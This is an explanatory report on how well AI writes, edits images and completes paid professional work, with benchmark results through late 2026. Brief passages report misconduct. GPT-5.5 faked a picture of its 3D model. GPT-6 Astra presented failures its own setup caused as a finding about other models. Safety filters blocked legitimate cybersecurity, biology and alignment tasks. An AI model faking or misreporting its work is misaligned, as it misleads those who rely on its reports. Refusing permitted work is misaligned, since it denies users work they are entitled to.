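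Such biases matter outside literature when employers use AI to screen job applications. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) had models score cover letters that other models had written for the same candidates. Every evaluator marked down letters from small models that people run on their own computers. When evaluators could also see the CV, the largest preference for any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 on the paper's scale, so the writing had the most influence when evaluators had little other information.

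### Sameness across texts

To test whether a model keeps telling the same story, researchers generate many texts and measure how much they overlap. A blind comparison can't show this, because each reader sees only a few of the model's texts.

The simplest measure is to count words. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including characters' names, places and professions. The researchers could examine the stories used in the later stages of training for one of the models, OLMo 3. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories (about 4%) contained any of the words, so the model wasn't simply repeating them as often as they appeared in those stories.

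Counting words misses stories that have the same plot in different words, so researchers also convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how close the lists are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used this method to argue that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and counted a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected to the baseline, which consisted of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if they express different ideas. Even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of pairs. Much of the reported sameness therefore came from sharing a prompt, though some remained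 after the researchers allowed for this.

The remaining effect is consistent with studies that compare models' writing with people's. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on Reddit. The models' plots were more alike than the people's, according to both human evaluators and three automatic methods. Telling the models what to avoid, or raising the randomness of their word choices, didn't solve the problem.

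A richer prompt seems to help more. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model a different author's biography for each text. Average similarity fell from 0.682 to 0.580, and by this measure the AI texts were more varied within a genre than the human ones. But texts that shared a biography had a similarity of 0.71, so the variety came largely from the prompts. Someone who types a one-line request will probably get something close to the default story.

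This matters most when many people use the same few models. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made them less varied as a group. A reader would notice the loss of variety only by comparing the stories.

### News answers

Factual accuracy needs a different kind of test, because readers who enjoy a text may not know whether it is true. The largest study of AI answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. They also graded how serious each problem was.

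Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. The Sofia Globe, a Bulgarian news site, reports that 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% had some problem when the journalists' less serious complaints are included.

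Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU also had some interest in a bad result, because broadcasters compete with these products for audiences and the EBU used the findings to press regulators to act. But journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant attributes a claim to the wrong broadcaster.

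The 45% figure describes the assistants of 2025, which were already improving. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. In October 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Without results for newer models, 45% can't be taken as the error rate of the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

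### Invented citations

False references do particular harm in legal and scholarly writing, where readers use references to check the claims. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Products that search a database before answering reduce this problem because they can link to a real document, but that document may not support the claim.

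*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 paper by Magesh and colleagues, tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. A lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed many of these errors.

Newer models are probably better. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses of Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). This is the judgement of one experienced user, who doesn't give an error rate. Even a low rate would matter in a paper with dozens of references, because the errors add up.

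### Everyday professional writing

Most writing at work needs to be clear, correct and quick to produce. In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals wrote texts such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. But the tasks required little knowledge of a particular client or company and little factual precision.

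A later experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, included a task where precision did matter. On tasks that suited AI, consultants with GPT-4 were about 25% faster and produced much better work. On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

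Checking an AI draft can use up the time it saved. If AI cuts a one-hour writing task by 40%, the writer has 24 minutes to verify the result before the saving disappears. That may be plenty for an email about a meeting but too little for a report with thirty figures from different sources. The time needed also depends on who is checking, since someone who already knows the subject can often spot a mistake without looking anything up.

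Both experiments used models from 2023, so the exact savings are out of date. Current models need less correction, but people also give them harder assignments, and none met Epoch AI's employee standard in the test that Hong describes. As of May 2025, no major benchmark tested reviewing work, such as checking a report's tone and clarity, although the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* ranked it as the second most common of six kinds of AI use.

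### Which claims about AI writing are overstated?

SmarterX's conclusion from the New York Times quiz, that "the writing gap has closed", is roughly right for short passages and general readers but overstated for literary writing as a whole. Trained writers strongly preferred human work to that of prompted models, and avid readers still preferred human translators in close comparisons with models from 2026. The first result is from older models, and nobody has repeated the comparison at the length of a novel.

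The opposite claim, that AI can produce only clichés, is also overstated. Fine-tuned versions of a 2024 model won over most trained writers with page-length pieces. Sameness is a weakness of default prompts, but varied instructions can reduce it, and some of the most striking figures for it came from a weak baseline.

Sales data provide a test outside the laboratory. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels, mostly sold on Amazon. Books with substantial AI text reached commercial scale and took places among the top sellers, and none disclosed the use of AI, according to a summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). But Holloway notes in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that titles with signs of AI sold less than human-written ones. Sales of AI fiction might fall if buyers knew how it was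 written.

Claims of reliability need the most caution, because readers can't tell from fluent prose that an attribution is false or a source is misused. An assistant can save a good deal of time when the author already knows the facts. If the author also relies on the assistant for the facts, the time needed to check them should be subtracted from the time saved.

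## How well does AI edit images?

An instruction-based image editor takes a picture and a request in ordinary words, such as "remove the people behind me", and returns an edited picture. As of late 2026, the strongest are OpenAI's GPT-Image models and Google's Nano Banana models. Their results usually look realistic, but a realistic picture can still contain the wrong change or changes nobody requested.

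### How an editor makes the new picture

Someone retouching a photo by hand in a program such as Photoshop changes selected pixels and leaves the rest exactly as they were. Most AI editors instead regenerate the whole picture. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) describes this as conditional generation, meaning the model produces a new picture guided by the original and the instruction.

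Many AI image editors use a method called diffusion. The model converts the photo and the instruction into lists of numbers that represent their content. It then starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, using those numbers to guide each step, until it has a compact version of the new picture. A decoder then turns this version into pixels. The model therefore has to recreate even the parts the user wanted to keep, and it can get them slightly wrong.

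Faces show the problem clearly because people notice tiny changes in them. *REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, struggled to reconstruct faces and fine detail. Replacing only its decoder significantly improved faces, patterns and text, so some of the damage had come from decoding, the last step, regardless of the instruction.

One remedy is to let the model redraw only a marked area and paste the result into the original. This works for removing a stain from a shirt, but not for making the whole scene look like sunset.

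### What counts as a successful edit

A successful edit makes the requested change, leaves the rest of the picture as it was, keeps people and animals looking like themselves, and has no defects such as blur or a misshapen hand. An editor can easily meet some of these requirements while failing others. For example, returning the photo untouched preserves everything but doesn't make the requested change.

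*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each edit from one to five for following the instruction, for preserving unrelated content and for looking plausible. An edit counts as solved only if it gets five on all three. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRADE* that what the editor must preserve depends on the request. If the task is to correct a curve in an economics diagram, everything else should stay the same. If it is to draw the product of a chemical reaction, the molecule will change but the drawing style shouldn't.

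AI's success rate at image editing depends heavily on the standard used. For *EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), three crowdworkers examined each of 783 edits from an older collection. They judged that 85% followed the instruction, but only 8% did so without anything unexpected, and 38% had significant visual defects. On average, they found six differences between the original and edited pictures, though most instructions describe only one or two.

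### What people ask for

Early tests mostly used instructions that researchers or models had made up. In one large training set, a significant share of the edits added a rainbow. Sushko and colleagues instead collected 57,000 examples from two Reddit communities where people ask volunteers to edit or restore their photos. The posts dated from 2012 to 2021, so humans almost certainly made the edits. There were far fewer requests to add something than in the artificial tests, and more to remove a stranger, fix the lighting or repair an old print. People were the main subject of about 55% of the pictures.

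*Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of how often AI could satisfy such requests. It analysed 83,000 Reddit requests and 305,000 edits that people had made in reply. Human raters judged that the best AI editors of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and SeedEdit, satisfied only about 33% of requests.

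The editors did worse on precise requests than on open-ended ones. They often changed the identity of people and animals or added touch-ups nobody had asked for. Many results would satisfy a request for a funny picture of a dog in space, but only a few would satisfy a request to remove one person from a wedding photo. People were the subject of 53.5% of requests, according to the study's appendix, so trouble with faces affected a large share of them.

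These results are for models from early 2025, several generations behind the current ones. The requests also came from people who chose to ask skilled humans on Reddit, so they may be harder than the edits phone users try every day. The 33% is best treated as a baseline for measuring progress.

### A test with professional retouchers

A more recent test comes from *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of California San Diego and Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. They built 600 sets, 20 for each of 30 types of edit, each with a photo, an instruction and two to four candidate edits. Some candidates came from a general editor, FLUX.2-klein-9B, and others from specialised methods, such as an object remover or a tool that adjusts brightness by formula.

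Five professional Photoshop retouchers sat together and picked every usable edit from each set of candidates, without knowing which method had made which. An edit was usable if it completed the instruction acceptably, so a set could have several usable edits or none.

| Usable candidates in the set | Sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the general editor | 254 | 42.3% |
| Only from specialised methods | 175 | 29.2% |
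| From both | 90 | 15.0% |
| None | 81 | 13.5% |

The general editor failed in 256 sets (42.7%), shown in the second and fourth rows. It did best at changes of style, where it was the only source of a usable edit in 73.8% of sets. Specialised methods were the only source in 72.5% of enhancement sets and 66.7% of geometry sets. This fits how the editors work, since a formula can rotate a photo by exactly the right angle and keep its content, while a generator has to redraw the whole photo.

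Xu and colleagues then tested whether the general editor simply needed more tries. An automated judge picked one edit from each set of the general editor's samples, and its pick was usable in 45.2% of sets. When the sets also included edits from specialised methods, the figure rose to 68.2%, even though they contained fewer of the general editor's samples.

The judge also passed over usable candidates. The general editor had a usable candidate in 57.3% of sets, about 12 points above the share in which the judge delivered one. With the specialised methods included, 86.5% of sets had a usable candidate, about 18 points above the delivered share. A person choosing from the same candidates could have done considerably better, but would have had to look through them.

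FLUX.2-klein-9B is a small open model, so its 42.7% failure rate doesn't apply to the leading editors. How far behind them it is depends on the task. On EdiVal, a test with explicit instructions, it scored 81.4 out of 100 for a first edit, against 84.3 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. It solved 12.9% of Yang and colleagues' reasoning tasks, while the best model solved 56.6%. The 42.7% also isn't an estimate of the failure rate for the mix of edits people request, because each type had the same number of sets.

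An agent that chooses the right editing tool must still decide how strongly to apply it. Someone who asks for a brighter photo may not say how much brighter. *GoldiBench* (2026) labelled 960 posts from photo-editing forums by whether each request named a command and an amount. It also tests how well agents judge the amount. When agents fail, they typically choose the right tool but apply it too strongly or too weakly.

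### Edits that need knowledge, reasoning or exact placement

The leading image-editing models have also been tested on harder tasks, in which they must work out what the new picture should contain. GRADE, published by Liu and colleagues in March 2026, contains 520 tasks, such as correcting a geometric diagram or modifying a chemical structure, across ten school and university subjects. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every criterion on 46.2% of the tasks, GPT-Image-1.5 on 16.0%, and the best open model on 2.7%. Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 perform comparably on other editing tests.

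Nano Banana Pro averaged 77.5 out of 100 for subject knowledge but succeeded on 46.2% of edits, because a single mistake fails the whole edit. That rule makes sense for textbook diagrams, where one wrong bond makes a different molecule. The model scored 95.8 for readability, so most of its failed edits would still look like competent diagrams.

Yang and colleagues published a more recent reasoning benchmark, RISEBench++, in October 2026. It has 1,000 tasks, and the researchers tested 58 models and agents on it. In some tasks, the editor has to show what a scene will look like later or after some event; in others, it has to trace a route or complete a puzzle on the picture. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came first with 56.6%. It solved 72.0% of the tasks about counterfactual situations, such as a world where a physical law is different, but only 27.0% of the logical ones.

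OpenAI's score on this test rose from 40.6% with GPT-Image-1.5 to 56.6% with a newer model. Its 16.0% on GRADE is probably out of date, because Liu and colleagues tested only the older model.

An experiment with FLUX.2-klein-9B suggests that editors fail at these tasks partly because they don't work out what the result should look like. When Yang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, work this out and describe it for the editor, the same editor's success rate rose from 12.9% to 40.5%. Most of the gain came on tasks where the editor could draw the answer once it had a description of it. On logical tasks, the rate rose only from 0.5% to 14.0%, because a puzzle also requires exact placement.

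Adding drawing tools and a model that checked the results brought the total to 48.0%. The last part of this gain may reflect edits that suit the benchmark's judge more than better editing, because the checker, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored two of the benchmark's three criteria.

*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) tested exact placement by giving five editors simple worksheets. Depending on the task, the editor must put a red mark where two lines cross, fill a shape, copy a circled letter or write the number of dots, without changing anything else on the sheet. In runs from June and July 2026, Nano Banana Pro passed 48.7% of 2,200 items, and no other editor passed more than 13.4%.

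Two of the eleven tasks required the editor to leave the sheet unchanged. On the other nine, Nano Banana Pro's pass rate was 45.1% and the other editors' was at most 3.2%, so most of the weaker editors' passes came from making no changes. InstructPix2Pix, an old editor, met the target for the answer in 322 outputs, but only one of those also met the preservation rule by leaving the rest of the sheet intact.

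Four volunteers got 96.1% of the worksheet answers right, which shows that the problems are easy for people. But the volunteers clicked or typed their answers instead of editing a picture, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would draw the solutions. Nano Banana Pro failed much more often on some tasks than on others. When the instructions were printed on the sheet, it passed 88.4% of the marking and filling items. It passed only 4.5% of the letter-copying items overall, partly because the automatic rule set a strict limit on stray red pixels. Human raters accepted nine of 24 copying results, while the automatic rule accepted three.

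| Test | Best score | Editor | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge, Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | 46.2% | Nano Banana Pro | None |
| Worksheets, Sugiyama and colleagues, August 2026 | 48.7% | Nano Banana Pro | 96.1% (answers only) |
| Reasoning, Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | 56.6% | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | None |

Sugiyama and colleagues didn't test any of OpenAI's editors, so 48.7% may not be the best that a model could do in autumn 2026.

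### Repeated edits

People often edit a picture several times, starting each round from the last result. The model redraws the whole picture each time, so small errors build up. *Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving Nano Banana Pro a picture, asking for an exact copy, feeding the copy back in and repeating the request 100 times. It did this with 12 pictures and used a thirteenth for requests to add objects.

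The first copy was almost always slightly cropped. After about five to ten rounds, noise was clearly visible, and colours and textures had shifted. A request to remove the noise didn't help. In a grid of portraits with four eye colours, all the eyes soon became red or blue.

The model also became worse at following instructions. In one series, the researchers repeatedly asked it to add one apple to a table. When the table had seven apples, the model failed three consecutive times to add another, though its summary of its own reasoning gave a new total of eight. In the next round, it added a whole row of apples.

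Images edited with Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 dev and Qwen Image Edit also degraded in shorter runs, with a different kind of noise for each model. The starting pictures were all AI-generated and included no realistic faces, so damage could appear after a different number of rounds in ordinary photos. Five rounds is an ordinary editing session, though few people will edit a photo 100 times.

The obvious precaution is to go back to the original photo. Xu and colleagues gave a system four attempts at each request and compared revising the latest result with starting every attempt from the original. Professional editors preferred the results of starting from the original in 102 of 144 blind comparisons and those of revising in 28, with 14 ties. Going back to the original helps with retries of one request, but it is harder to do with a series of different requests, because each edit usually has to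 keep the previous ones.

### Human and automated judgements of edits

Nearly all the scores for the leading AI image editors come from automated judges, so the judges' accuracy matters. In *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect pictures from AI editing, five people rated the same 300 results. On average, two raters agreed on whether an edit had succeeded 82.1% of the time. A Gemini model matched the majority's verdict on 87.0% of the results, and a Qwen model on 71.9%. Gemini's higher figure doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because the majority verdict of five people is steadier than one person's verdict and so easier to match.

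AI judges have improved quickly. In EditInspector, which tested models from August 2024, the best one detected significant defects with 65.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. By September 2026, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro beat the best of five human experts by about eight points at answering questions about images. Most of the other 22 models scored near 60%. However, the test used single images, and judging an edit also requires comparing it carefully with the original.

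That comparison is still a weak point. Yang and colleagues checked their judges against four people on 200 edits. The correlation was 0.84 for following the instruction, 0.61 for preserving the rest of the image and 0.41 for visual plausibility. The disagreement on plausibility was smaller than 0.41 suggests, because the judge's scores were on average only 0.27 points from people's on the five-point scale. When nearly every picture looks plausible, the scores vary little, so even small disagreements can lower the correlation. The weaker agreement on preservation matters more in practice, because users of image editors have complained about unrequested changes since 2025.

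Xu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy depends on what it is shown. They counted a judge's top choice as correct if the retouchers had called it usable. The model Qwen3.8-27B was correct 71.6% of the time when it scored candidates one at a time, and 73.6% when it saw them all together. But on enhancement edits, seeing them together lowered its accuracy from 65.0% to 36.8%, perhaps because correct enhancements are subtle and more dramatic candidates stand out beside them. Adding close-ups and measurements of brightness, colour and position raised its accuracy to 80.3% on enhancement edits and 81.3% overall. This fits the Center for AI Safety's experience with its judge of freelance work, which couldn't inspect files closely.

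Older quality formulas, which score a picture without comparing it to the original, do much worse. Tang and colleagues tried 23 of them on the degraded copies, and only two, both based on recent large models, consistently detected the damage. On one popular scale, where lower is better, a clean picture scored 34.1 and its ruined twentieth copy scored −9.8. A company that used such a formula to choose training pictures could select the damaged ones over the clean ones.

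Taesiri and colleagues found that AI judges such as OpenAI's o1 rated edits differently from people and may prefer AI edits to human ones. GRADE's judge may also favour the benchmark's winner, Nano Banana Pro, because both come from Google. But Nano Banana Pro also led on the worksheets, where a fixed program did the scoring and agreed with human raters on 95.5% of a sample, so a biased judge is unlikely to explain most of its lead.

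### Popular edits and client-ready edits

Public leaderboards such as Image Edit Arena rank AI image editors by asking people to vote between two results. Each vote records only which picture someone prefers, so a picture can win even if a client would reject both. Tang and colleagues chose Nano Banana Pro partly for its high rank on that leaderboard, but it spoiled pictures within ten rounds of editing. Voters who see only a single edit would not see this damage.

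Preference rankings also depend on which requests are used. Sushko and colleagues trained an editor on their Reddit examples and collected 4,196 human preferences on real requests. Their editor beat the best of six older open models by 165 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 72% of direct comparisons. MagicBrush, one of those six, came fifth of the seven editors. But on GenAI Arena, a leaderboard that uses artificial requests, MagicBrush scored higher than the Reddit-trained editor, 1107 to 1043.

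An edit for paid work has to be acceptable, which is what the five retouchers judged. The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to whole design projects. A client may also need things that a voter doesn't check, such as the original resolution or a logo that is exactly right.

In photo restoration, people can prefer results that are less accurate. Sun and colleagues tested Nano Banana 2 on blurred, old and damaged pictures. Viewers consistently preferred its results to those of specialised restoration models, but it tended to add too much detail and sometimes changed the content. When the prompt didn't tell it to stay faithful to the original, it seriously altered an average of two pictures in 35, for example by inserting an object. When the prompt did, the average fell to 0.5. The prompt with the best scores for visual appeal had the worst scores for similarity to the true picture.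 Viewers who have never met the person in an old portrait could easily prefer a sharp face without knowing that it is inaccurate.

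## How much paid professional work can AI agents complete?

AI agents can complete a small but fast-growing share of paid projects. In July 2026, the best agent on a benchmark of real freelance projects completed about 16% of them well enough for a client to accept. On two other tests of professional work, leading models scored 65% and 74%. The three tests use different work and define success differently. A model can score 65% even if an employer would have accepted none of its work without changes.

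### Real projects from freelancers

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They discarded most of the 550 projects they collected this way and added some from other sources. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work that the professional delivered.

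The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them and charged $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

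The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on borderline work, which is more common now that agents have improved. Evaluations also took only 11.4 minutes on average, and a client who had to use the files might find more faults.

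### From 2.5% to about 16%

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Scale AI reports that those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper work. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 0.8%.

Many of the early failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

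The test conditions may have made some of these early scores too low. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The researchers then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety improved the agents' working conditions again. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The previous best was 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

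The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but some of the increase came from the better setup. The July models are easier to compare with each other because they worked under nearly the same conditions, although Fable 5 had a larger budget to cover its higher prices. With 240 projects, the margin of error on a score near 16% is about five percentage points. Fable 5's lead is probably real, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could be due to chance.

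Some articles give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and a newsletter from the same week, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). The Decoder reports that evaluators had judged only 218 of the model's projects when the US government restricted access to it. A score of 16.1% matches 35 successes in 218 projects, and 15.8% matches 38 in 240, so evaluators probably judged the remaining 22 projects later and accepted three of them.

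Fable 5 is no longer the newest model in its family, so the best agents of December 2026 may well do better. But newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.25%, below several older systems.

### Why a client would refuse the ring

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is narrow and pointed at both ends, instead of the original rectangular emerald cut. The agent received a photo of the ring and a table of specifications. It had to deliver a 3D model of the new version and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

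Scale AI describes an early attempt at what appears to be the same job. The agent ignored the client's file and submitted two AI-generated images that looked amateurish and showed different rings. Fable 5's ring was much better, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client wouldn't accept the ring as finished work.

A client could reject the first attempt at a glance but would have to look closely to find the faults in Fable 5's, and the automated judge described earlier could easily miss them. In another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model.

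### Length and cost

Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which holds fairly well for programming. But the Center for AI Safety found that on the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents can finish some digital art or coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly.

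A maximum number of hours is therefore a poor measure of which freelance work agents can do. An employer needs to know what the work involves, such as whether the agent must listen to a recording or check a 3D model.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. If every project had used the full amount, each accepted result would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of about $600 for the professionals' work. Actual costs were presumably lower, because the researchers set the limit high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it. But a client would also have to pay someone to check the results, since only about one in six was usable.

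### A research organisation tests its own work

Freelancers usually get a brief with everything they need, whereas employees have to learn how their organisation works. The Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI's test of its own work described earlier, are closer to regular employment because the models got the context a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart list five areas for the test's 11 tasks: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design.

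In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff graded the models' work against a rubric of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 results with an average score of 65%. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The missing requirements included the most important ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them. An employee who fixed the report's wording and charts would still have to repeat the experiment.

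In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart with far too much information, while Epoch AI's own designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at learning a standard from examples than at following clear instructions.

A model can score 65% on a rubric without completing a task. If a task has ten requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 90% per requirement, it would succeed about 35% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows that the number of completed tasks can stay near zero while the rubric score rises, and then increase quickly.

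Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test useful for newer models but lowers the average score, so the 65% is not an estimate of how much of Epoch AI's total work a model can do.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in the November run, and Hong reports the same for the four other models tested. Epoch AI's standards may be stricter than many employers', but the graders do this work themselves and have to rely on the results, so they know what they would accept.

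### GDPval: comparisons with experts' work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations. Brand and Burnham explain that its developers started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP) and chose 44 occupations that involve a lot of digital work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports on an insurance claim. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average.

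Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, they don't know which version came from AI. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, at 74%. Experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%.

Counting ties can greatly change the gap between models. GPT-5.2 with extra-high reasoning effort won 50% and tied 21%. It trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by ten percentage points in wins, but by only three when ties were included. GPT-5.2 Pro's result of 74% wins and ties is also several model generations old. Brand and Burnham already considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed.

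They also mention two weaknesses. About 5% of the tasks involve predictions or analyses of periods that have since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Little is known about whether the experts judge the work as a paying customer would or are swayed by its appearance. A report could win a comparison because it is well formatted, even if a customer would later find a serious error in it.

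### Agents' Last Exam and the choice of tasks

Agents' Last Exam is also meant to cover many kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise both this benchmark and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They think a benchmark for the leading models should focus on fields where those models will have the most impact.

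Published success rates on Agents' Last Exam range from about 25% to a later figure of 59.3%. Newer models could explain some of this difference, but so could a different metric or a smaller selection of tasks. Clark reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit, so a change of metric alone can make a difference this large. Comparing two scores on Agents' Last Exam therefore measures progress only if both use the same tasks and scoring rule.

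Kan and colleagues built GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Safety filters lower these scores by sometimes stopping the models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. The law and finance tasks normally give no partial credit, which also keeps scores low.

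### Why the results differ so much

Suppose an agent prepares a quote for medical equipment and gets one price wrong. An expert who compares it with a professional's quote might still prefer it, because it is clearer and covers more of what the customer asked. A grader checking it against 20 requirements would give it 95%. A sales manager would refuse to send it, because the customer could hold the company to the wrong price. All three judgements could be reasonable, but only the manager's shows whether the work was ready to use.

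| Test | Work | Standard of success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, about 7 hours each | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from one employer | Share of rubric requirements met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports, same results | 11 tasks from one employer | Employer accepts the work without changes | 0% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
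| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, about 29 hours each | A reasonable client would accept the work | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

The two Epoch AI rows give the clearest evidence that the standard matters, because the models, tasks and outputs are the same in both. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in the work they test as well as in their standards. Versions of GPT-5.2 scored 71% to 74% on GDPval, but GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. People compared the AI's work with a professional's on both tests, so the difference in standards is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

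The kind of work probably explains more of the difference in results. GDPval tasks usually call for text or office files, which models handle well. Most Remote Labor Index projects call for visual or audio work, such as a 3D model or an animation, which agents have trouble checking for faults. The projects' greater length may matter less than one would expect, since agents did no worse on the longest ones.

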